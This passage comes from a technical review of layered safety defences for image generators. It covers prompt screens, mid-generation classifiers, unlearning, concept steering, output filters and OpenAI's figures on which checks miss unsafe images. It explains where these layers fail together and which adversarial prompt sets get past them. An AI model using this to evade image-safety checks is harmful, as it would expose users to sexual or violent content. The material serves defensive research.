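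After 20 of 50 steps, the classifier caught 88% to 94% of the unsafe pictures from the five generators in its training data. On four other generators it caught 65% to 87%, with the lowest figure on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Between 8% and 18% of the pictures it flagged were safe, on test sets where roughly half the pictures were unsafe. In ordinary use, where unsafe pictures are much rarer, the same error rates would mean that most of the runs it stopped were harmless. F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end, as the picture became clearer, so stopping sooner saves more computing but causes more mistakes.

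Yang and colleagues report that *FlowGuard* does far better than existing detectors, but those detectors had not been trained on half-finished pictures, and one of them flagged every picture it was given. The comparison shows that an ordinary output filter won't work at step 20, but it doesn't establish that *FlowGuard* is better than one on the finished picture.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, avoid decoding the picture altogether. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network twice at every step, with and without the prompt. Their method, CSTI, takes the network's internal activations from both runs and subtracts one from the other:

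$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

The difference shows how the prompt is changing the picture. CSTI summarises it after steps 5, 10 and 15, and a simple linear classifier decides whether to stop. Li and colleagues train the classifier on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, with no adversarial prompts. To set the threshold, they run another 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops a new request only if at most 14 of those 200 scored as high or higher.

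For the main comparison, every method was instead adjusted to wrongly block 5% of 300 harmless prompts. At that setting, CSTI caught an average of 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe requests, depending on the generator. Its worst result was 78.4%, on MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Stopping after step 15 cut the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72%. On harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones, the false alarm rate was 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with 3.5 Medium, after some extra training on prompts from the same collection.

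These detection rates can't be compared with those for *FlowGuard*, because Yang and colleagues labelled each run by its final picture, while Li and colleagues count unsafe requests, including those that would have produced a harmless picture anyway. CSTI is in effect partly a prompt check. Even after five steps, it caught 88.4% of nudity requests and 85.2% of violent ones, when Liu and colleagues' SafeRedir detector could detect almost nothing from the picture alone. CSTI may therefore miss more of the same requests as prompt screening than a filter on the finished image would. It also needs the generator to make both predictions, and some few-step models make only the prompted one.

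### Repairing the picture instead of refusing it

A filter that blocks an image leaves the user with nothing, even when only a small part of the image was unsafe. SafeEditor is designed to change that part and keep the rest. It is a single model that can both interpret and generate images. It takes the prompt and the finished image, describes in text what is wrong, and produces an edited version. It then checks the edit and repeats the process until it finds nothing more to change.

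Zhang and colleagues trained it on 27,253 examples. For each one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 made a picture, and GPT-4o checked it against a written policy and rewrote the prompt if necessary. Stable Diffusion then made a new picture from the new prompt, and this repeated for up to four rounds. Only about 9,200 examples took two or more rounds, while 5,500 came from safe prompts and 12,595 took one round.

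SafeEditor lowered the share of unsafe images from 14.7% to 5.7% among pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from two sets of harmful prompts. SAFREE, the concept-editing method, reached 6.2%. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety text to the prompt, reached 3.1%, but its pictures matched the prompts much less well, while SafeEditor's matched almost as well as pictures made with no defence. SafeEditor still left nearly two-fifths of the unsafe pictures unsafe, so a service would probably want to keep a filter after it.

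SafeEditor's false-alarm rate on I2P is 0.35%, compared with 16.9% for LlavaGuard, but the comparison is biased in SafeEditor's favour. Zhang and colleagues count a false alarm only if SafeEditor still hasn't accepted a harmless picture after three rounds of editing. If it needlessly puts a jacket on someone and then accepts the result, that doesn't count, whereas every mistaken flag counts for a filter like LlavaGuard.

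### When the filter is also the judge

SafeEditor's training data used GPT-4o's judgements of which images needed editing, and GPT-4o also provided the reference labels for the false-alarm test. LlavaGuard and ImageGuard were trained on other policies, so some of SafeEditor's advantage may come from having been trained and tested on the same model's judgements.

The problem is worse when one detector serves as both filter and judge. Suppose a share $u$ of the pictures that pass the filter are really unsafe. A judge that catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others will report

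$$\text{measured rate}=r\,u+f\,(1-u)$$

If the judge is the filter itself, at the same threshold, then $r$ and $f$ are both zero, because the filter has already removed every picture the judge would flag. The measured rate is then zero whatever $u$ is, so a filter that missed nine-tenths of all unsafe pictures would get the same perfect result as one that missed none.

A separate judge fixes this but introduces its own errors. Suppose a generator makes 100 unsafe pictures and 900 harmless ones, and the filter blocks 90 of the unsafe ones and nothing else. Ten unsafe pictures remain among 910, or 1.1%. A judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 8 of the ten and 45 of the harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 5.8%. As the filter improves, the judge's false alarms make up more of the measured rate. Researchers can in principle solve the formula for $u$, but if they assumed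 a false-alarm rate of 5% when the true rate was 5.5%, they would be off by more than half of the rate they are trying to measure. And if the filter and the judge miss the same pictures, such as painterly nudes, the judge finds fewer of the remaining unsafe pictures than its overall recall suggests.

Separate judges are more useful for comparisons. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image models on data with different amounts of unsafe material and used four classifiers to judge the output. For one model, the unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, but all four put the main models in the same order. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, however, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter gave different orders for two unlearning methods.

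The choice of test pictures can also make an evaluation circular. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of image editing, scored the *UnsafeBench* pictures with OpenAI's Moderation API, then kept the 330 safe pictures with the lowest scores and the 330 unsafe pictures with the highest. This suited the study, which needed a clear contrast. But using the same set to test the API, or a detector much like it, would give a flattering result because the set leaves out the pictures that are hard for the API to classify.

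Human graders can find harms that no detector has a label for, as the reviewers did for *FVH-Bench*. Yang and colleagues also had people label their test pictures, although a vision-language model had labelled the training pictures. Grading only the pictures that a detector has flagged corrects its false alarms but leaves its misses hidden, so graders also need a random sample of the pictures that passed.

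Human graders also disagree with each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.79 for the 400 images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* but only 0.47 for Qu and colleagues' much larger and more varied set. Human grading is also slow and unpleasant, and Qu and colleagues did all of it themselves so that nobody else would have to look at the images.

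### What gets past image checks

Harms outside a detector's labels get through most easily. Stable Diffusion's filter has no concept for hate symbols, and NudeNet has no label for bloody wounds. A written policy can cover far more, but someone still has to think of each category. Zhang and colleagues left political content out of SafeEditor's training because it depends too much on culture and circumstances.

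Some harm isn't visible in the picture. A photograph of a woman in a swimsuit may be harmless if the model invented her and abusive if someone made it from a picture of a colleague. A medical certificate may be a template or a forgery. To distinguish these cases, the filter would need information about who the person is, whether she agreed, or what the user plans to do. The prompt sometimes helps. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images in *FVH-Bench* from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also had the prompt. But a user trying to evade the filter can write a misleading prompt, and a check that relies on the prompt is less independent of prompt screening.

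Borderline pictures are a different problem for filters, because there may be no right answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' training examples, one edit puts a nude figure in revealing clothes and a second leaves it fully dressed. They describe the middle picture as between safe and unsafe. GPT-4o flagged it for another edit, but a different judge might have accepted it. Layers that soften pictures could produce many like this, as Safe Latent Diffusion does when it puts a nude figure in a bikini. A filter applied afterwards would then have to classify the pictures people agree on least.

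## Experiments that combine layers

Few researchers have tested several defences on the same requests and compared the combination with each defence alone. The most direct test pairs unlearning with concept editing. Depending on the settings, adding the second layer greatly improved the results, barely changed them or made them worse.

### Unlearning and steering on the same prompts

Shin and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea published the test in November 2025. They made four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO, a method that unlearns unsafe content using pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. Each version had a different β, the setting that controls how closely the model has to stay to the original. The values ranged from 250, which gives the strongest unlearning, to 2000, which gives the weakest. They ran each version alone, with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its medium strength, and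 with SAFREE.

The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and the NudeNet classifier to detect unsafe images. The violence test used 150 prompts from I2P and the Q16 classifier. The table shows the defence success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced no unsafe image. The number in brackets is a preservation score, which measures how closely the images resemble the original model's, with 1 meaning identical.

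| Harm | β | DUO alone | DUO + SLD | DUO + SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 89.7% (0.54) | 94.7% (0.54) | 93.7% (0.55) |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6% (0.70) | 93.7% (0.68) | 84.2% (0.65) |
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6% (0.77) | 71.6% (0.74) | 68.4% (0.67) |
| Nudity | 2000 | 44.2% (0.80) | 48.4% (0.78) | 56.8% (0.68) |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7% (0.32) | 56.0% (0.31) | 54.0% (0.31) |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3% (0.63) | 77.3% (0.64) | 78.7% (0.60) |
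| Violence | 1000 | 61.3% (0.82) | 76.0% (0.78) | 79.3% (0.73) |
| Violence | 2000 | 18.7% (0.92) | 58.0% (0.83) | 57.3% (0.75) |

Adding a steering method raised the success rate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. The largest gain was on violence with the weakest unlearning, where either method raised the success rate from 18.7% to about 58%. On nudity with β at 500, DUO with SLD blocked one more prompt than DUO alone, while DUO with SAFREE blocked eight fewer.

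Shin and colleagues describe the combined performance as often "marginal or even degraded", despite a gain of almost 40 points, because they compare success rates at equal preservation and steering also changes the pictures. On violence, adding SLD to DUO with β at 2000 lowers preservation from 0.92 to 0.83. Unlearning harder instead lowers it by about as much, and DUO alone with β at 1000 scores 61.3% at 0.82, so SLD added very little by that standard. SAFREE looks even worse on nudity. Added to the weakest DUO model, it blocks 56.8% of prompts at a preservation of 0.68, while DUO alone with β at 500 blocks 92.6% at 0.70.

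The summary fits the nudity results better than the violence results. With β at 1000, DUO and SLD together block 76.0% of the violent prompts, with a preservation of 0.78. DUO alone blocks at most 75.3%, and its preservation at that strength is only 0.63.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the developer can retrain the model. A developer who can should ask whether steering works better than stronger unlearning. One who has downloaded a weakly unlearned model and can't retrain it gains a lot from adding SLD to reduce violent content, even if the pictures change somewhat.

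Shin and colleagues don't specify which prompts the preservation score uses. If it includes the harmful ones, even a perfect defence would lose points, because it has to change the images those prompts produce.

### Why the listed words stop working

Shin and colleagues' explanation follows from SLD's formula. The correction is the difference between the model's prediction with the unsafe text and its prediction with no prompt, multiplied by a weight $\mu$ of at most 1. After unlearning, the unsafe words have little effect on the model's prediction, so that difference is close to zero and no permitted value of $\mu$ can produce a large correction.

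Suppose again that the model predicts 0.20 for some element with no prompt, 0.25 with the user's prompt and 0.30 with the unsafe text. At a guidance scale of 8, SLD at full weight changes the result from 0.60 to −0.20. Now suppose unlearning lowers the prediction for the unsafe text to 0.21, but an adversarial prompt still produces nudity through different wording, with a prediction of 0.25. The result is 0.20 + 8 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.52, close to the 0.60 it would be without SLD.

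SLD may not make even that small correction, because it sets $\mu$ to zero wherever the prompted prediction exceeds the unsafe one by a set threshold. In the original model, the prompted prediction was lower than the unsafe one, so SLD applied the correction. After unlearning, the prompted prediction is 0.04 higher, so SLD does not correct this element if the threshold is below 0.04.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) could cause a worse problem, because it trains the model to reverse an unsafe word's effect. Suppose that, for one element, the model predicts 0.20 with no prompt, 0.15 with an adversarial prompt and 0.25 with the reversed word. If SLD subtracts the word's effect at full weight, the result is 0.20 + 8 × (−0.05 − 0.05) = −0.60, compared with −0.20 without SLD. The correction then strengthens the adversarial prompt's effect. This is a prediction from the formula, as Shin and colleagues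 tested only DUO.

If their explanation is right, SLD should help most where unlearning is weakest, because a weakly unlearned model still responds to the unsafe words. The violence results fit this well, with SLD changing success by −4.7, +2.0, +14.7 and +39.3 points from the strongest unlearning to the weakest. The nudity results don't fit, because SLD never adds more than about 5 points, even to the weakest DUO model, which lets through more than half the prompts.

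SLD at medium strength may do little against Ring-A-Bell prompts, with or without unlearning. Running it on the original model with the same prompts would settle this, but Shin and colleagues didn't report that test. Na and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, report a nudity success rate of 76% for SLD without unlearning, compared with 8% for the undefended model. If SLD also reached 76% here, it would work much better on the original model than on the weakly unlearned one, where SLD and unlearning together reached only 48.4%. But Na and colleagues' pictures had a preservation score of 0.65, so they probably ran SLD at a stronger setting.

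### Whether the explanation covers SAFREE

SAFREE removes the component of the prompt's embeddings that lies close to a list of unsafe phrases, and Na and colleagues point out that it does so independently of the diffusion model. DUO retrains the denoising network but not the text encoder, so the unsafe phrases have the same embeddings before and after unlearning. SAFREE therefore makes the same edit to the prompt in both cases, and no term in its formula shrinks to zero.

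A broader version of the explanation might still apply. Prompts that get past DUO presumably express nudity in wording that its training didn't cover. If SAFREE's list of phrases doesn't cover that wording either, SAFREE removes a meaning the model no longer responds to and leaves the part that still produces nudity. Both layers would then miss the same unusual wording, so their failures would be correlated, but neither layer would be disabling the other.

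Correlated misses can explain why SAFREE adds little, but not why success fell from 92.6% to 84.2%. SAFREE may turn some prompts into unusual embeddings that DUO's training never covered. The drop could also be due to chance, since the 8.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples of 95. SAFREE raised success on nudity at two of the other three strengths, so the table doesn't show consistent harm.

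### Replacing the words with a learned embedding

If the model no longer responds to the listed words, steering has to use something it still responds to. Shin and colleagues replaced the word lists in both steering methods with an embedding learned from unsafe images, which still represents the harm to the unlearned model. The table compares the word lists with the embedding for the weaker DUO models, again with preservation in brackets.

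| Harm | β | SLD, word list | SLD, learned | SAFREE, word list | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6% (0.74) | 98.9% (0.63) | 68.4% (0.67) | 95.8% (0.59) |
| Nudity | 2000 | 48.4% (0.78) | 93.7% (0.71) | 56.8% (0.68) | 94.7% (0.63) |
| Violence | 1000 | 76.0% (0.78) | 88.0% (0.69) | 79.3% (0.73) | 94.7% (0.68) |
| Violence | 2000 | 58.0% (0.83) | 76.0% (0.79) | 57.3% (0.75) | 83.3% (0.71) |

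In every row, success rises and preservation falls. At equal preservation, the gain on nudity can be small. The weakest DUO model combined with SLD and the learned embedding blocks 93.7% at a preservation of 0.71, while DUO alone with β at 500 blocks 92.6% at 0.70. The gain on violence is much clearer. SAFREE with the learned embedding blocks 94.7% at a preservation of 0.68, nearly 20 points above the best result for DUO alone.

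An embedding learned from one DUO model also worked on the other three, with success rates between 90.5% and 100% on nudity. The original model produces a harmful picture from the same embedding. This suggests that unlearning leaves some of the original model's representations of nudity intact, and that different strengths of DUO leave similar ones.

These results support the explanation but do not prove it. A learned embedding might be a better description of nudity than a list of phrases, in which case it would also improve SLD on a model that had unlearned nothing. Shin and colleagues do not report testing it on such a model. They also used NudeNet both to select the images from which they learned the embedding and to judge the results, so the embedding may be tuned to the kinds of nudity that NudeNet detects.

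The experiment is also small. It tests one unlearning method on one base model from 2022, and each prompt accounts for about one percentage point in the nudity results. Shin and colleagues' method also requires a collection of harmful images, and they extract a separate embedding for each unlearned model.

### Steering by what the picture shows

Safe Text embedding Guidance avoids the problem in another way, by steering with a safety score for the predicted picture. Unlearning doesn't change what the scoring model recognises, so the correction shouldn't disappear. Na and colleagues added several steering methods to DUO models, but tested these combinations only on violence. Their own method, Safe Text embedding Guidance, gave the best results, which fits Shin and colleagues' explanation.

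SafeRedir also checks the image as it forms, but it uses a small network trained in advance. Liu and colleagues added it to ten models that had already unlearned nudity. It reduced the success rate of harmful prompts for all ten, both on fixed prompt sets and under UnlearnDiffAtk. The table shows four of the ten, and SafeRedir on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. ConceptPrune unlearns by removing parts of the network linked to the concept.

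| Unlearning method | MMA-Diffusion, unlearning only | MMA-Diffusion, with SafeRedir | UnlearnDiffAtk, unlearning only | UnlearnDiffAtk, with SafeRedir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7% | – | 9.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| ESD | 5.9% | 5.0% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| UCE | 38.7% | 26.7% | 82.8% | 12.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 75.7% | 48.1% | 100% | 17.2% |

These results support Liu and colleagues' claim that SafeRedir strengthens existing unlearning methods, but combining it with another method often lets more through than using SafeRedir alone (first row). SafeRedir alone lets through 1.7% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and eight of the ten pairs let through more. On I2P it lets through 0.7%, and nine of the ten pairs let through more. A developer who already used SafeRedir and added Unified Concept Editing (UCE) would raise the share of MMA-Diffusion prompts that get through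 from 1.7% to 26.7%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, five pairs do better than SafeRedir alone and five do worse.

This looks more like interference than correlated misses. SafeRedir removes about a third of the unsafe images that the ConceptPrune model produces from MMA-Diffusion prompts. On the same prompts, it removes about 98% of the original model's unsafe images, if that model is at least as unsafe as the pruned one. One possible reason is that SafeRedir learned to detect unsafe content from the original model's partly denoised images, and an unlearned model's may look different. But changed weights don't always disable SafeRedir, which suppressed more than 99.5% of nudity from explicit prompts on six other variants of Stable Diffusion that it hadn't been trained on. Those prompts were much easier than MMA-Diffusion's, so the two results can both be right.

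Adding SafeRedir also repaired some of the damage from unlearning. The share of pictures that still contained a person rose by 9 percentage points for ESD and by 31 for Receler, another unlearning method.

### Three stages in one system

*InGuard*, published by Alibaba in September 2026, reports a much larger test on current models. Its system has three stages, none of which changes the image model's weights. First, a small classifier grades each request from the prompt's embeddings. It blocks the worst requests, sends risky ones to the second stage, and lets the rest through unchanged. The second stage, SAGE, edits the embeddings of the risky prompts. Finally, a detector checks every picture about halfway through generation.

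SAGE builds on SAFREE, which either leaves a word alone or replaces its embedding completely, depending on whether its score $r$ exceeds $1+\alpha$. SAGE blends the original embedding $p$ with the cleaned one $\hat p$:

$$\tilde p=(1-g)\,p+g\,\hat p,\qquad g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. With invented settings of $\alpha=0.01$ and $\tau=0.005$, a word that scores 1.009 gets 45% of the edit and one that scores 1.011 gets 55%. SAFREE would leave the first untouched and fully replace the second. SAGE also removes only the kind of content that the classifier predicted, so a gory prompt isn't pushed away from a cartoon character.

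The detector relies on a property of flow-matching models. If $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture, and $v$ is the direction of travel that the model predicts, the detector can examine the estimate

$$\hat{x}_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

The model has already calculated $v$, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. When the detector stops a generation, it saves at least half of the denoising steps.

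The developers tested InGuard on RevGen, their set of 10,000 prompts. A vision-language model wrote most of them, in English and Chinese, by describing real images from the internet. A language model rewrote some to include cartoon characters. About 2,400 prompts are pornographic, 2,100 are gory, and 2,500 ask for one of five protected characters. The developers compared InGuard with a prompt screen and an output filter, a conventional pair of layers outside the generator. The table shows the share of all requests that ended in an unsafe image and the share of harmless requests that each system blocked or distorted.

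| Model | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, screen and filter | Unsafe, InGuard | Disturbed, screen and filter | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 52.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 55.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 43.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 51.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

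InGuard's developers report that it reaches a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbs 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than the conventional pair. About half the requests would have been safe anyway, so counting only those that would have produced an unsafe image is more informative. The unsafe rate with InGuard is 2.3% to 3.8% of the rate without a defence.

On four of the five models, InGuard let through about as many unsafe images as the conventional pair did. Its main advantage was that it made fewer mistakes on harmless requests, partly because of where the developers set the thresholds. The conventional screen blocks a prompt at level 3 of 5 for pornography, a level that covers lingerie and see-through fabric, while InGuard only edits such prompts and blocks at level 5. The developers say they compared complete systems, not classifiers at matched thresholds.

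The measure of disturbance also leaves out the many requests with a risky prompt that would have produced a safe picture. InGuard's classifier flags between 35% and 47% of all requests whose original picture was safe. A flag usually leads to an edit rather than a refusal, but someone who asked for a picture of lingerie and got one of a winter coat wouldn't be counted in the last column.

### What each stage contributes

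*InGuard* tests each stage separately but doesn't remove one stage at a time and rerun the rest. The paper acknowledges that its system comparison therefore can't identify what each part contributes.

Separate tests give some indication of how well each stage works. The classifier flags 95% to 99% of the requests that would produce an unsafe image, slightly more than the conventional screen does. SAGE is by far the weakest stage. It makes 30% (HunyuanImage-2.1) to 68% (FLUX.2-klein) of the unsafe images from flagged prompts safe, compared with 21% and 58% for SAFREE on the same models. The halfway detector's F1 score is 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a filter on the finished image. The only ablation removes the first phase of the detector's training, in which it learns to interpret latents. This lowers F1 by up to 4.3 points with 5,000 safety-training examples, but by no more than 1.0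 with 50,000.

These figures allow a rough check for correlated misses. On Z-Image-Turbo, the classifier flags 98.8% of the requests that would turn out unsafe, SAGE fixes 67.0% of those, and the detector catches 95.6% of unsafe pictures. If the stages missed independently, the share of unsafe requests that got through would be at most

$$\big(0.012+0.988\times 0.33\big)\times 0.044\approx 1.5\%$$

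The true figure under independence would be lower, because this calculation ignores the prompts that the classifier blocks outright. The measured share is 3.6%, more than twice the calculated figure, probably because pictures that SAGE has failed to fix are harder for the detector than ordinary unsafe pictures. For FLUX.2-klein, the same calculation gives 3.0%, compared with a measured 3.3%. For InternVL-U, it gives 4.4%, compared with a measured 3.6%, but this result is inconclusive because the classifier blocks more prompts outright on that model.

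All the measured rates depend on one judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The developers checked about 1,000 of its labels by hand, and more than 98% were correct. However, an error rate of 1% or 2% is about as large as the unsafe rates in the table. The same model labelled the training data for the classifier and the detector, so they may have learned its mistakes. The training and test prompts came from the same process, and the developers report no results for the complete system on adversarial prompts.

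InGuard has no unlearning stage, and all five image models have open weights, so anyone who downloads one can run it without InGuard. The results therefore apply only to companies that host the models.

### Output filters on unlearned models

An obvious way to protect an image service is to unlearn unsafe concepts and then filter what the model still produces. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that measured how well an output filter works on an unlearned model, and none that tested unlearning, concept editing and output filtering in every combination. Companies may have run such tests privately.

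Researchers tend to treat filtering and unlearning as alternatives. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) studies prompts that combine harmless concepts into a harmful picture. It tests eight filters, one of which combines two image classifiers, and several unlearning methods as a separate class of defence.

The closest evidence is Ziv and Sharif's results for DICE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, where NudeNet flagged 3.2% of the images and Stable Diffusion's own filter flagged 43.1%. If NudeNet were always right, at most 3.2% of the images would be unsafe and get past both unlearning and the filter, and possibly almost none would. But the published totals don't show how many of the images NudeNet flagged were also caught by the filter, and the filter's conditional miss rate depends on that overlap. Anyone with the saved images and both sets of labels could calculate the rate without generating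 more images.

### A test of every combination

Testing all eight combinations of the three layers requires only four sets of pictures, because an output filter doesn't affect how a picture is generated. The sets come from the original model and the unlearned model, each with and without steering. Experimenters can save every picture and apply the filter afterwards. They can test a filter that stops generation halfway in the same way, as long as they record its decision and let the generation finish.

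An experiment needs enough prompts to measure its rarest outcome. To measure a filter miss rate of about 20% to within 5 points, experimenters need roughly 250 unsafe pictures for each type of harm. Getting that many requires generating about 3,100 pictures if unlearning leaves 8% of them unsafe, or 12,500 if unlearning and steering together leave 2%. In Shin and colleagues' nudity test, only seven unsafe pictures remained with β at 500, too few to evaluate a filter applied afterwards.

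How much the first two layers add to each other can be expressed as

$$I=\frac{r_{\text{both}}\;r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{unlearning}}\;r_{\text{steering}}}$$

where each $r$ is the share of pictures that are unsafe. A value of 1 means that steering removes the same fraction of unsafe pictures whether or not the model has unlearned anything. A higher value means that it removes a smaller fraction after unlearning. If all 100 requests are unsafe with no defence, unlearning leaves 20, steering leaves 8 and the pair leaves 20, then $I$ is 12.5. Shin and colleagues' results don't allow this calculation, because they didn't report SLD or SAFREE without DUO.

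Results for individual prompts help to show whether a high value comes from correlated misses or from interference. A prompt that one layer stops alone can still get through the pair if a layer changes the picture, but not if both layers only block requests. Experimenters should therefore count the prompts that either layer stops alone but the pair lets through, starting from the same random noise each time. At least eight of Shin and colleagues' nudity prompts fit that description, since DUO alone blocked 88 and DUO with SAFREE blocked 80.

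To hold over-blocking constant, the experimenters could adjust each combination until it blocks or distorts, say, 3% of a fixed set of harmless requests, then compare the unsafe rates. They should repeat this with weak and strong unlearning, since Shin and colleagues' results differed so much between the two. Including one steering method that uses a list of words and one that examines the picture would also help, because unlearning seems to weaken the first kind more. A model that played no part in training or running any of the layers should judge the images, and human graders should check a sample.

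The prompts also need to cover more kinds of harm. Shin and colleagues tested nudity and violence. Liu and colleagues tested only nudity when they combined defences against unsafe content. InGuard's developers tested pornography, gore and cartoon characters, and they name hate and privacy as the next categories to explore.

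## What is measured and observed in deployed systems

Companies that run image generators have data that academic researchers lack, and OpenAI has published some of it. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many unsafe images from OpenAI's own generator its prompt check would have caught, how many its image check would have caught, and how many got past both. The counts show how often two commercial layers miss the same unsafe image, although OpenAI was testing its own product with prompts it hasn't released.

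### Which layers OpenAI describes

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists improvements to the model, refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that screen prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a new generator built into the GPT-4o model, with more checks. According to the addendum, the chat model can refuse a request outright. If it passes the request on, classifiers check the text and any uploaded picture. After generation, a detector for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor" check the result. The monitor is a model OpenAI trained to apply its written policies to text and images.

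Images 2.0, from April 2026, and Images 2.5, from September, keep roughly this arrangement. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also describes filtering the training data to reduce explicit and other harmful material, and checking an uploaded photograph together with the requested edit.

OpenAI documents output filtering, prompt screening and training-data filtering. The cards for the three recent generators don't describe unlearning or concept editing. OpenAI may use methods it doesn't publish, but it needs unlearning less than a company that releases its model weights does.

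The nearest thing to concept editing is in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request, and can search the web, before it makes a picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one, so the user gets a different picture from the one they asked for. OpenAI describes this as a change to the request, not as a correction to the embeddings or the denoising steps.

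### What chat refusals added in 2025

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o stack with and without the chat model's refusals. On prompts adapted from attacks by outside testers, the refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%. But the share of acceptable requests that the system didn't refuse fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The table gives these results as rates of unsafe outcomes and wrongful refusals, and adds two other prompt sets from OpenAI.

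| Prompts | Unsafe, without chat refusals | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, without | Wrongly refused, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The same extra layer stopped about 36% of the unsafe outcomes that the other layers had let through in the first row, 19% in the second and only 4% in the third, so its value depended heavily on the prompts.

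The prompts in the last row led to the most unsafe images and the fewest wrongful refusals, which is odd because OpenAI chose them to resemble what the product receives in practice. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Perhaps harmful requests from ordinary users look much like harmless ones, so the layers seldom blocked either. The way OpenAI selected or graded the prompts could also account for it.

The extra layer's effect on wrongful refusals also varied by subject. On the outside testers' 364 prompts about erotic content, chat refusals lowered the unsafe rate from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%, a much smaller rise than for all subjects together. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report wrongful refusals, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from them how much over-blocking accompanies the later unsafe rates.

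### Two checks on the same images

OpenAI used Images 2.0 in its ordinary "instant" mode to generate 3,112 images from prompts meant to break OpenAI's policies. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus of those judgements, 685 images (22.0%) violated policy. OpenAI then assessed which checks would have caught each unsafe image.

The image check caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27 (3.9%). If the two had missed independently, they would have missed

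$$0.127\times 0.228\approx 2.9\%$$

or about 20 images. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 1.4, compared with 3.9 for the two identical layers in the earlier invented example. OpenAI's checks come much closer to independence, presumably because one examines the request and the other mainly the picture. A standard statistical test gives about a 5% probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance, so even the modest overlap isn't certain.

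The image check still does somewhat worse behind the prompt check than alone. It missed 27 of the 156 unsafe images that the prompt check had missed (17.3%), compared with 12.7% of all 685 unsafe images.

The prompt check was still worth adding. With the image check alone, 87 of the 3,112 prompts (2.8%) would have given the user an unsafe image, compared with 27 (0.87%) with both checks.

This is a good design for measuring overlap, because both checks judge the same cases and neither changes the picture. But OpenAI doesn't say how closely the grader is related to the monitor that does the blocking, so the 685 may leave out images that both miss. Running the grader ten times reduces random mistakes but can't correct one that it makes every time.

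### Why thinking mode gained so little

In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 generations (6.7%) violated policy, less than a third of the rate in instant mode. But the checks missed 58 of those 464 (12.5%), compared with 3.9% in instant mode. An unsafe image would therefore have reached the user in 0.84% of generations, almost the same as the 0.87% in instant mode. If the checks had missed only 3.9% in thinking mode too, the figure would have been 0.26%.

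The combined miss rate was higher in thinking mode because each check missed a larger share of the unsafe images, not because the two checks tended to miss the same ones. The image check alone missed 23.1% of unsafe images and the prompt check alone missed 52.2%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss 12.0% of unsafe images, close to the observed 12.5%.

We can work out from OpenAI's totals which kinds of unsafe image became rarer. The next table sorts the images by which check would have caught them, with the thinking-mode counts scaled down to 3,112 generations.

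| Caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode, scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 | 78 | −83% |
| Image check only | 129 | 82 | −36% |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 22 | −63% |
| Neither | 27 | 26 | −4% |
| All unsafe images | 685 | 208 | −70% |

Thinking mode removed most of the images that both checks would have caught anyway, but almost none of those that both would have missed. This is consistent with thinking mode filtering out the easier cases and leaving the harder ones. The reasoning model transforms the requests it recognises as harmful, which are largely the ones the prompt check also recognises, and the rest go through to the later checks.

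With no image check, the prompt check removed 77% of the unsafe images in instant mode but only 48% in thinking mode. The interaction measure $I$ from the discussion of combined experiments is therefore about 2.3 for thinking mode and the prompt check.

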